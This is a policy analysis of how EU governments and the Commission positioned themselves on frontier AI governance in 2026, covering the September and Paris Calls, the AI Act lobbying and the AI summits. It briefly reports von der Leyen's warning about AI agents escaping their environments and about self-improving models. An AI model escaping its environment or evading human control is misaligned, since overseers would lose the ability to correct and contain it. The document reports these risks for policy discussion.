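France, Germany and Italy all signed the Bletchley Park declaration on 1 November 2023, which warned of possibly catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Nine days later, in Brussels, their officials opposed binding rules for such models. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can take a risk seriously and still prefer self-regulation. But their signatures were evidently a poor guide to what they would do when a binding rule was at stake, and the same may be true of the signatures of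 2026.

### Von der Leyen backs pacing

On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei's essay, von der Leyen endorsed pacing in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), which lists the speech's initiatives, includes a plan to bring the main frontier labs together to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". According to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026), she gave no date for the meeting and named no companies.

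Von der Leyen's speech was unusually stark for a Commission president. She warned of AI agents escaping their environments, hacking on a new scale and models that improve themselves. Her case for slowing down rested largely on the word of the companies' chief executives. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, as quoted in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). But the chief executives did not all agree, and Zuckerberg had publicly taken the opposite view the day before. A regulator with its own technical staff could have drawn on its own assessment of the risks instead.

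Reactions to von der Leyen's remarks were mixed. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing her copy Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, noted her directness but said she had not offered clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, or a plan for what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, thought it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening its digital rules. Uuk's last point seems the most serious, because von der Leyen offered to help companies slow down voluntarily but did not say what would happen if they didn't.

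She also told Parliament that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from her 2025 speech, in which she described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. It is also quite different from the French government's view. If a country has no frontier developer, a global slowdown does it little harm and may even give its companies time to catch up. For a government that wants its own company at the frontier, it matters a great deal whether the slowdown applies to everyone or only to those already in the lead.

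Von der Leyen promised to cooperate with "like-minded partners like Canada, the United Kingdom and others" on testing models, verification, early warning and security. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was in the chamber. Von der Leyen did not need any member state's approval to make this promise, because the address sets out the Commission's own programme.

### The September Call

Five days later, as governments gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal by national leaders. Norway is not in the EU, and they sought signatures from around the world.

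The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests, each to a different group:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and the evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations, which would include the EU, should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
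3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, meaning agreed levels of dangerous ability.

The leaders use strong language but commit to little. They ask companies for mandatory testing, but a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors, and no government promises to pass a law. They speak of exploring an institution, without committing to found one. Although the leaders repeat the warning that development could outpace the ability to manage its risks, they do not ask anyone to slow down. In the press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Støre went a little further, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that allows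 people to stay in control. Stubb said in the same release that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperating was the right choice.

Leaders from 20 countries had signed by the launch on 21 September. Eight of the countries were EU member states: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, because the president leads foreign policy together with the government while the prime minister handles EU affairs. The other countries were Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission.

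A day later, 21 countries had signed, but the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not among them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). France reportedly appears on a later list. By 2 November, about 30 countries had signed, including "several" EU member states (Teraz.sk, 2026, *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI*). The last firm count of EU signatories is therefore eight, or nine with France, and the number may well be higher by now.

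The eight original signatories represent about 38% of the EU's population and would have fallen far short of a qualified majority in a Council vote. They included only two of the 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004, Estonia and Latvia. Lithuania, their neighbour and the next holder of the Council presidency, was not among the first to sign. A missing signature is weak evidence of opposition, because Stubb and Støre left the text open for others to sign, and a government that did not sign in the first few days may have been slow or had little warning.

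The signature of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, stands out. In 2023 a German government under a different chancellor had argued for model cards without penalties, but by signing the Call, Merz asked for mandatory testing and outside evaluators. The summer's incidents were probably a major reason for the change. Aleph Alpha's decline as a frontier competitor may also have contributed, since it left Germany with less to lose from rules on models. But most of the Call's demands on companies already apply to the largest providers under the AI Act, so Merz was taking on little that was new.

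It is unclear whether von der Leyen needed the Council's approval to sign the Call. After the dispute over Swiss payments, the Council's lawyers concluded that the Commission needs such approval even for non-binding texts that it signs in its own name. The published Call does not mention any approval. The Commission could argue that an open appeal by individual leaders is different from a text agreed with other governments. That is reasonable, but it also implies that her signature does not commit the EU.

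### Macron's Paris Call

Seven weeks later, France produced its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It came out of a meeting on 9 November that Macron held in Paris and by video with about 50 people, including Altman and Amodei. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the six countries that signed. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

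Only three of the six countries that signed the declaration on AI safety are in the EU, and the Commission did not sign it. Germany, Spain and Ireland had all signed the September Call but did not sign this declaration. Two companies, Black Forest Labs from Germany and Domyn from Italy, signed it although their own governments had not. The declaration also remained open to new signatures.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. They also commit to complying with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, under the oversight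 of those authorities and with independent evaluation. The phrase "competent national authorities" does not fit EU law well, because the competent authority for general-purpose models under the AI Act is the Commission, which was not a party. The drafters may have chosen it to suit countries outside the EU as well, such as Canada or Bahrain.

The published versions differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian version leaves verification out. The omission could be a slip or a late edit, but verification is the hardest of the four to agree on, because it means letting outsiders check whether companies and governments keep their promises.

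Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the companies had promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was weak, with no shared limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the US or China, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. CeSIA's criticism seems fair, but the Paris Call has one advantage over the September Call in that some of the companies it concerns have signed it. The two are also compatible. The Paris text names the September Call as part of the groundwork, which suggests that no deep disagreement kept France off the first list. Macron may have wanted a French initiative first, though that is a guess.

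### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

Four days after the Paris meeting, the leaders of all 27 member states held their first dedicated discussion of AI. Costa had invited them to Dublin because Ireland held the Council presidency (Costa, 2026, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*). The Irish government had hosted a separate conference there on 14 October to open a "European AI Innovation Month" (Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *International AI Summit*).

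Costa wanted the leaders to discuss how the EU could become more competitive and less dependent in AI, and how it could contribute to international cooperation on governing AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). The guests reflected both aims. The leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known people warning about AI. Norway's government, which was not taking part, had publicly asked the EU before the meeting to focus on concrete results.

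Leaders spent much of the day in Dublin discussing money. The Commission wants to build seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, reported that the plan had stalled because member states were fighting over competitiveness spending in the 2028–2034 EU budget. Von der Leyen said she expected the gigafactories to mobilise about €30 billion, and estimated that Europe's wider ambitions for technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion. Macron called for faster decisions and for European AI companies to have access to computing power, capital and customers at home. He also announced that he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, would host European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December.

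The leaders did talk about safety. After the meeting, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation and said that the EU would return to the issue in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). He also wanted AI's effects on society to be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit that year. But these were Costa's remarks, and leaders do not adopt formal conclusions at informal meetings. Xinhua mentions no agreed text on frontier AI.

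At the same meeting, the leaders were willing to act jointly on the war in Ukraine. By the afternoon, Costa had announced a European negotiating team made up of the EU institutions, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. He said Europe had to speak with "one clear and united voice". Nobody proposed anything similar for AI, though the need was less pressing because there were no negotiations to join.

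### Eight governments compared

Signatures are the easiest evidence to compare. The table adds one older text, the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit of May 2024. The British government listed the signatories in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). They agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks, for instance by helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

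| Country | Joint paper against binding model rules, 2023 | Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | September Call, at launch | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Yes | No, but reportedly later | Yes, as host |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Netherlands | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finland | No | No | Yes, as co-initiator | Yes |
| Ireland | No | No | Yes | No |
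| Spain | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poland | No | No | No | No |

A "no" can mean several things, including that the summit's host did not invite the state. Finland, Ireland and Poland, for example, may not have had the chance to sign at Seoul.

Finland and the Netherlands have the most consistent record in 2026, having backed both new texts from the start. The Dutch government also published both texts itself, and its foreign ministry classed the November one as a diplomatic statement in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Neither country has a frontier developer to protect, though the Dutch have an unusual stake in the chip industry. Jetten's plans with Macron suggest that the Dutch government sees no conflict between safety rules and building up European technology.

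France wants to help European AI companies grow and to lead the diplomacy, and its position on model rules has changed a lot since 2023. In November Macron signed up to outside evaluation overseen by public authorities, which is much closer to what Parliament wanted in 2023 than to the joint paper. Germany has moved in a similar direction and almost reversed its views. In 2023 Berlin wanted to regulate the uses of AI but not the models. In November 2025 the German and French governments together asked for a year's delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, and ten months later Merz was calling for mandatory tests of frontier models. Both moves help the many German companies that use AI in their products, while the burden of testing falls mostly on American developers.

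Spain has consistently been more supportive of regulation. Its officials drafted the tiered compromise in 2023, and its government set up a national agency for supervising AI before the Act required one. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez signed the September Call, but there is little official material on what Spain would want from a new international institution. Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, also signed, while his ministers were chairing the Council. His signature is mildly surprising given how much American technology companies matter to the Irish economy, and it suggests that the Irish government did not expect them to object.

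There is less evidence about Italy. Its parliament passed a national AI law in 2025, and its government put AI high on the agenda when it chaired the G7 in 2024, so its absence from both texts in the autumn of 2026 was not due to lack of interest. It may have joined the September Call since then. There is hardly any evidence about Poland, and probably too little to tell where it stands on an international institution for AI. When Poland chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, its officials were open to delaying parts of the AI Act, but that concerned the burden on companies and is little evidence of its views on frontier AI.

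### One position or several statements?

None of this amounts to a common position among the member states. Von der Leyen spoke for the Commission, Finland and the Netherlands were the only EU members to sign both Calls at launch, and the one meeting that included all 27 leaders was mainly about investment.

The statements do agree in part, though. Both Calls ask for independent evaluation of frontier models and for sharing information about serious incidents, and von der Leyen's list for cooperation with Canada and the UK starts with evaluation. The AI Act already requires the largest providers to test their models and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A common position on these points would mostly ask the rest of the world to do what European law already requires, and no government seems likely to object. Von der Leyen also endorsed pacing, but neither Call asks for it, and no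 group of member states has taken it up jointly. A new international institution has more support than pacing but less than evaluation and incident sharing, with at least eight governments willing to explore the idea.

There is a case for letting member states keep acting on their own. Stubb and Støre got 20 countries on five continents to support a text without waiting for the EU, and they could include Norway and Canada as equals. A text that all 27 EU governments had to approve might have come too late for the UN meetings and might have been weaker. Smaller groups can also go first and let others join later, as France seems to have done.

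As a result, other governments cannot tell which of these texts Europe would support in a negotiation. An American official who dislikes the idea of an international institution can point out that most member states had not signed up to it in September. A Chinese official looking for a European partner has to choose between Paris, Helsinki and the Commission, whose president has promised to talk to the labs about slowing down but has no mandate from the Council to negotiate a slowdown.

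The February 2027 discussion could change this if it takes place at a formal European Council meeting and the leaders adopt conclusions on frontier AI. Costa would need every government to agree to those conclusions, including Italy's and Poland's.

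## How can companies, researchers and campaigners influence European positions?

Governments and the Commission decide what the EU says about AI abroad, but companies, researchers and campaign groups try to influence it. Most documented cases concern EU law, above all the AI Act and its code of practice, because that work took years and left records. Lobbying over summit declarations is much less well documented. The cases involving EU law still matter for diplomacy, since European negotiators mostly ask other countries for things that EU law already contains.

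Much of the evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence. Their counts of meetings come from public registers, and they obtained many of the lobby papers through freedom of information requests, so this material is fairly reliable. Their conclusions about what the lobbying achieved call for more caution, because a law can resemble a company's request for reasons other than lobbying.

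### Where a text is still open

| Entry point | Who decides | When the text is open | Useful input |
|---|---|---|---|
| National ministry | The minister, usually after talks with other ministries | Until it sends instructions to its diplomats in Brussels | Short papers with proposed wording and effects at home |
| Commission drafting | The commissioners, on the basis of drafts by the AI Office and other departments | Before the Commission publishes a proposal or goes to the Council | Technical data, legal drafting |
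| Council working party | National officials, then ambassadors or ministers | From the first draft to the vote, which may be weeks or days | Line edits that a government adopts as its own |
| European Parliament | Its elected members (MEPs) | Before committee and plenary votes; it has no vote on summit declarations | Amendments, briefings |
| Summit host's agenda team | The host government | Mainly before the first draft goes to other governments | Themes, side events, ready-made initiatives |
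| Expert groups and standards committees | Their chairs or members, though officials may have to approve the result | Throughout the drafting | Detailed technical text, regular attendance |
| Public consultation | The body that runs it | Between fixed dates | Written answers, often on a set form |

The Council stage for summit texts is often too short for outsiders to have much influence. Before the Bletchley Park summit it lasted one weekend, so anyone who wanted to change the text needed to have convinced a ministry or the British hosts beforehand.

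Expert committees are open for longer, but taking part requires more staff. Civil society groups held only 9% of the seats on the committee that writes European AI standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). A participant in such work said it takes hours every week, which most campaign groups cannot spare.

Public consultations are the easiest way to put a view to governments, although their effect is also the hardest to trace. Before Ireland took over the Council presidency in July 2026, its government asked the public what the presidency's priorities should be. It received 484 submissions, 62% of them on the last day, according to its *Public Consultation on the Development of the Priorities and Policy Programme*. Non-profit groups sent 37% and businesses 23%, yet competitiveness and growth was the most prominent theme.

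In its submission, Meta asked that the Commission withdraw a planned law on manipulative design in apps, as The Irish Times (2026) reported. The Irish foreign minister, Helen McEntee, also met the company on 4 June to discuss the presidency's priorities, according to PPC Land's *Ireland minister meets Meta ahead of EU presidency*. She said afterwards that they had talked about reducing unnecessary regulatory complexity. But the Irish priorities closely followed what von der Leyen had wanted since 2024, as Tech Policy Press noted in *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe's Digital Agenda Is Really Set*. Meta may have been pushing for something the Irish government was going to do anyway.

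### Money and meetings

The tech industry's declared annual spending on lobbying the EU institutions rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Ten companies and associations accounted for €49 million of the 2025 total, according to Euronews (2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* puts the number of tech lobbyists at about 890, with 437 passes to enter Parliament. AI was their most common topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

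LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a newer, much lower figure of €73 million, but this covers only the 23 biggest spenders and doesn't show that overall spending fell. Those 23 spenders' total had risen by 58% since 2020.

All these sums are rough. Companies declare their own spending, and registration is not legally mandatory, as the Green MEP Freund (2026) notes. LobbyControl found at least 16 entries across all industries that seemed implausibly high. The totals cover all digital policy and leave out lobbying of national governments, which mattered greatly in 2023.

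Meeting counts give a better idea of access. Of the 97 meetings on AI in 2023 that senior Commission officials had registered by the autumn, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The group later put the corporate share for 2023 at 78%. MEPs' meetings were somewhat more balanced. Two-thirds of their 277 meetings were with industry and a tenth with civil society.

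### The foundation model lobbying of 2023

In the autumn of 2023, Google and Microsoft sent member states position papers with suggested wording for the AI Act. Meta sent a 134-page document that set out the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council in three columns and "Meta's suggestion" in a fourth. A national official could have copied text from it straight into a negotiating brief, and few campaign groups could have produced anything like it. Microsoft was also well informed enough to send governments a paper responding to the idea of separate tiers for models on 13 October, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering them.

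European start-ups had less money but better access to their own governments. Mistral had 22 employees, and its adviser Cédric O was a former French digital minister who had called for more regulation while in office. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though people write malware in it.

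Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, had dinner with Macron at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. In its lobby papers, the company asked for rules on applications but not on models, which became the German government's position.

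The companies got only part of what they wanted:

| What companies asked for | What the AI Act says |
|---|---|
| No rules for models as such (Mistral, Aleph Alpha) | All providers of general-purpose models have duties, with some exemptions for open-source models |
| Rules only for the most capable models (Microsoft), and only in high-risk uses (Google) | The most capable models face extra duties however customers use them |
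| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft) | Providers must publish a summary of their training data |
| No reference to independent experts (Microsoft) | Providers of the most capable models must test them but may do so themselves |

Corporate Europe Observatory calls the outcome a major victory for the industry, and notes that negotiators dropped most of the duties Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights. Mensch said Mistral could live with the final text, but the text imposed some duties on models, and Mistral had argued against any. The lobbying probably strengthened French and German resistance, though both governments also had their own reasons to want a national AI champion. The US government had also sent suggested edits, and wanted experts to be only "sufficiently" independent.

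Mistral was also negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether it had acted as a front for the American company. The overlap does not prove that it had, since both companies wanted lighter rules and would have lobbied for them anyway.

### A thousand people draft a code

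The AI Act left many details on general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice. The AI Office opened the drafting to anyone with a relevant interest who signed up by 25 August 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September, and a consultation on the code drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission. The thirteen independent experts who wrote the code received another 354 written comments on the first draft, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

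Model providers also had separate workshops with these experts at each stage. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* lists fifteen American companies among the providers, nearly half the total. Other participants submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. During meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, where they say officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

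Defenders of the provider workshops usually argue that people writing technical rules need companies' knowledge. Only the developers know in detail how they train and test their newest models, and experts who never spoke to them could easily demand a test that nobody can run. Signing the code was also voluntary, so the drafters had to learn what companies would accept. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. Google, by contrast, complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

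This is a good argument for holding the workshops. It does not justify keeping them closed to scrutiny, and participants said that the organisers never circulated the minutes they had promised. Without minutes, academics and other outside specialists had no chance to challenge a company's claim that a measure was unworkable. The arrangements drew two further complaints:

- Campaigners said that the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had conflicts of interest, and planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman, as Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.
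- Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access again near the end.

The clearest sign that lobbying had an effect is a change between the second and third drafts of the code. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the risks that providers must assess to the optional ones, and the third draft moved it. The drafters also softened several copyright duties into "reasonable efforts". They may have had legal reasons, because the companies argued that the code went beyond the AI Act, which is a fair objection to a text meant only to help companies follow the Act. Still, the identical wording and the quick result make this one of the stronger cases of company influence.

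Companies had less success opposing external testing. Industry had pushed back against it, and the US government's mission to the EU had criticised the code in a letter to the Commission (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Despite talk of dropping the requirement, the final version of July 2025 made independent external evaluation mandatory for signatories with the most capable models (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Signatories are exempt if their model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Kris Yotam's wiki). Microsoft had wanted independent experts out of the AI Act in 2023, but the code brought back a weaker version of the idea. Both Calls of 2026 then advocated independent evaluation worldwide.

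### The call to delay the AI Act

In 2025 the industry sought to delay the Act. Of two trade associations, CCIA wanted to postpone it until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes or standards were ready, and DigitalEurope wanted the same delay only for high-risk uses. Meta wanted to pause both implementation and enforcement. In July the Commission said it would not delay the Act at that time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. But in November it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses by almost a year and a half.

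Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the requests with the proposal, which closely resembles what DigitalEurope asked for. Companies again had more access than civil society, with 114 of the 138 people at five Commission workshops before the proposal coming from companies and 9 from civil society. But the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, which gave the Commission another reason to act. The French and German governments also wanted a delay, and the Trump administration was pressing for one, so it is difficult to say how much the lobbying added.

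The duties for general-purpose models, the more important part of the timetable for frontier AI, took effect on schedule in August 2025, so Meta did not get the general pause it wanted.

### Campaigns aimed at the summits

Campaigners have tried to influence the AI summits since the first one. Soon after Bletchley Park, the Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* urged governments to prohibit AI systems that make long-term plans until developers could prove them safe. It also called for a ban on openly releasing the most capable models and for summits twice a year. Governments agreed to neither ban at Seoul, and the gap between summits has since grown from nine months to sixteen.

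For the Paris summit, The Future Society, the French platform Make.org and academic partners ran a consultation in the autumn of 2024 that reached more than 10,000 members of the public and about 200 organisations. The French organisers had already chosen the main themes by then, including work and AI in the public interest. The consultation may have affected the emphasis within those themes, but it is hard to find a commitment in the final statement that resulted from it.

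The most ambitious campaign was the Global Call for AI Red Lines, organised by the French safety group CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at a high-level UN meeting on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international bans on certain uses and behaviours of AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

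With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement. The closest European-led text is Stubb and Støre's September Call, which has a passage about convening states when models cross capability thresholds. Convening states is much weaker than prohibiting something, and the incidents of summer 2026 probably did more than the campaign to get leaders to sign the Call. CeSIA was still complaining about the lack of shared limits when Macron published the Paris Call in November. The campaign had excellent access to the UN stage but has so far had little visible effect on what governments have agreed.

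Campaigners can also use summit texts in domestic debates. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* cites the Seoul commitments to argue that governments should turn their AI safety institutes into regulators that license frontier developers.

The next summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit and invites outsiders to register "Road to Geneva" events. Two Swiss officials helped moderate a round table for ICT4Peace and GenAI Zürich's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), which also drew on 55 written submissions. In May 2026, other officials joined an online workshop with more than 65 participants, where civil society groups asked for a formal role in setting the agenda and a public register of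 commitments, each with a named owner and a deadline. The organisers' account, the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), records no Swiss promise on either request.

### How a proposal on incident reports could reach Geneva

Suppose some Dutch researchers want governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents, a request already made in the September Call. Only the Geneva dates in this calendar are fixed. The dates from April to mid-June are estimates based on the intervals at which the Council worked before the Paris summit.

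| When in 2027 | What happens | What the researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| January | Lithuania takes over the Council presidency | Send the Dutch ministry a page with exact wording |
| February | EU leaders return to AI, according to Costa | Ask for a sentence on incident reports if they adopt conclusions |
| January to May | The Swiss team prepares the summit | Offer it the same wording, perhaps at a Road to Geneva event |
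| Around 12 April | The Council authorises the Commission to negotiate | Have Dutch officials raise the proposal before this |
| Around 25 May, 1 June and 11 June | The Council working party discusses drafts | Supply edits to the Dutch and other friendly governments |
| Around 15 June | The final text reaches the governments | Very little |
| 21–22 June | The EU endorses the declaration | Publish what the text does and does not promise |

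The researchers might propose on their page that governments "will share reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, using a common form". Dutch officials would first ask what counts as serious and whether companies object. Companies probably would object, since a report can reveal trade secrets or expose them to lawsuits. It would help the researchers to talk to a few companies beforehand and prepare an answer.

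Lawyers in the Council would point out that the AI Act lets the Commission pass confidential information to a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that protects it. Some governments would also want to exclude anything related to national security. The EU's position might then become that governments should "share information on serious incidents, subject to confidentiality and national security". This wording is weaker but still useful, and the eight member states that signed the September Call at its launch would have little reason to oppose it.

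The Commission would take this line to the Swiss drafters, who need wording that Washington and Beijing will accept if they want both to sign. By June the sentence could easily say that participants will "explore ways to exchange lessons from incidents", which commits nobody to sending a report. The researchers could avoid some of this weakening by asking for less at the start. A promise that the AI Office and two or three foreign safety institutes will publish a common reporting form by December 2027 specifies who is responsible and by when. If the full summit would not accept even that, the same governments could announce it on their own in Geneva, provided the Council had approved the AI Office's part.

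## What was agreed at each AI summit, and what part did Europe play?

Governments agreed on five main texts, all non-binding, at the four AI summits held so far. The summits have no charter, fixed membership or permanent staff, so each host has largely decided the purpose of its own summit. Whether a sentence on incident reports could remain in a text negotiated in Geneva therefore depends a good deal on the Swiss government as host.

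| Text | Who signed | US | China | UK | EU member states signing beside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first | No | Yes | No | 27 |
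| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the first summit to discuss the dangers of frontier AI and to present Britain as the country dealing with them. On the eve of the summit, he wrote in a post reprinted in The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that Britain was leading the way in AI and would develop it "in the right way".

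The meeting was small, with about 150 participants according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included the Chinese government, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, although some politicians in Sunak's own party had objected to inviting China. The list also included the European Commission, the governments of France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, and EU companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. No Nordic or eastern member state was on the list.

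*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The signatories named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies to address them, while accepting that approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This wording left room for the EU's AI Act, American voluntary measures and Chinese controls on AI, which helps to explain how the EU, the United States and China could all sign.

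On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with ten companies on a more specific plan for testing new models before and after release, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants included France, Germany, Italy and the company Mistral, but not China. Each government would make sure that outsiders tested the models developed in its own country. That gave little to European countries with no such models, but the governments also planned to share results, where they safely could, with countries where companies would deploy the models, which include most of Europe.

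The summit also commissioned a scientific report. Under the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), Yoshua Bengio would chair the work, countries would have seats on an advisory panel and British officials would run the secretariat. The scientific report was to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for governments with opposing policies to support it. In her speech at Bletchley, von der Leyen recalled having suggested something similar, a body like the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses research on climate change.

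She also went well beyond the declaration. Von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, proposed a system with four parts:

- independent scientists with public funding and access to supercomputers
- internationally accepted procedures for testing AI safety
- a standard practice of reporting and following up every significant incident
- international alerts, based on warnings from trusted sources

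She took aviation as her model, where investigators publish what they learn from errors and airlines act on it. She wanted binding rules as a backstop to self-regulation, and an AI Office, which did not yet exist, that would work with similar bodies around the world. The EU was closer to completing an AI law than any other participant, but eight days later French, German and Italian officials opposed the law's rules for foundation models.

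Some participants wanted more than the declaration promised. According to the British account, several expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that developers should have to prove some models safe before release, or that governments should test models early in training. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

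### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit, which was smaller and partly online. The Korean government made innovation and inclusion official goals alongside safety, so the agenda had begun to widen before France took over as host.

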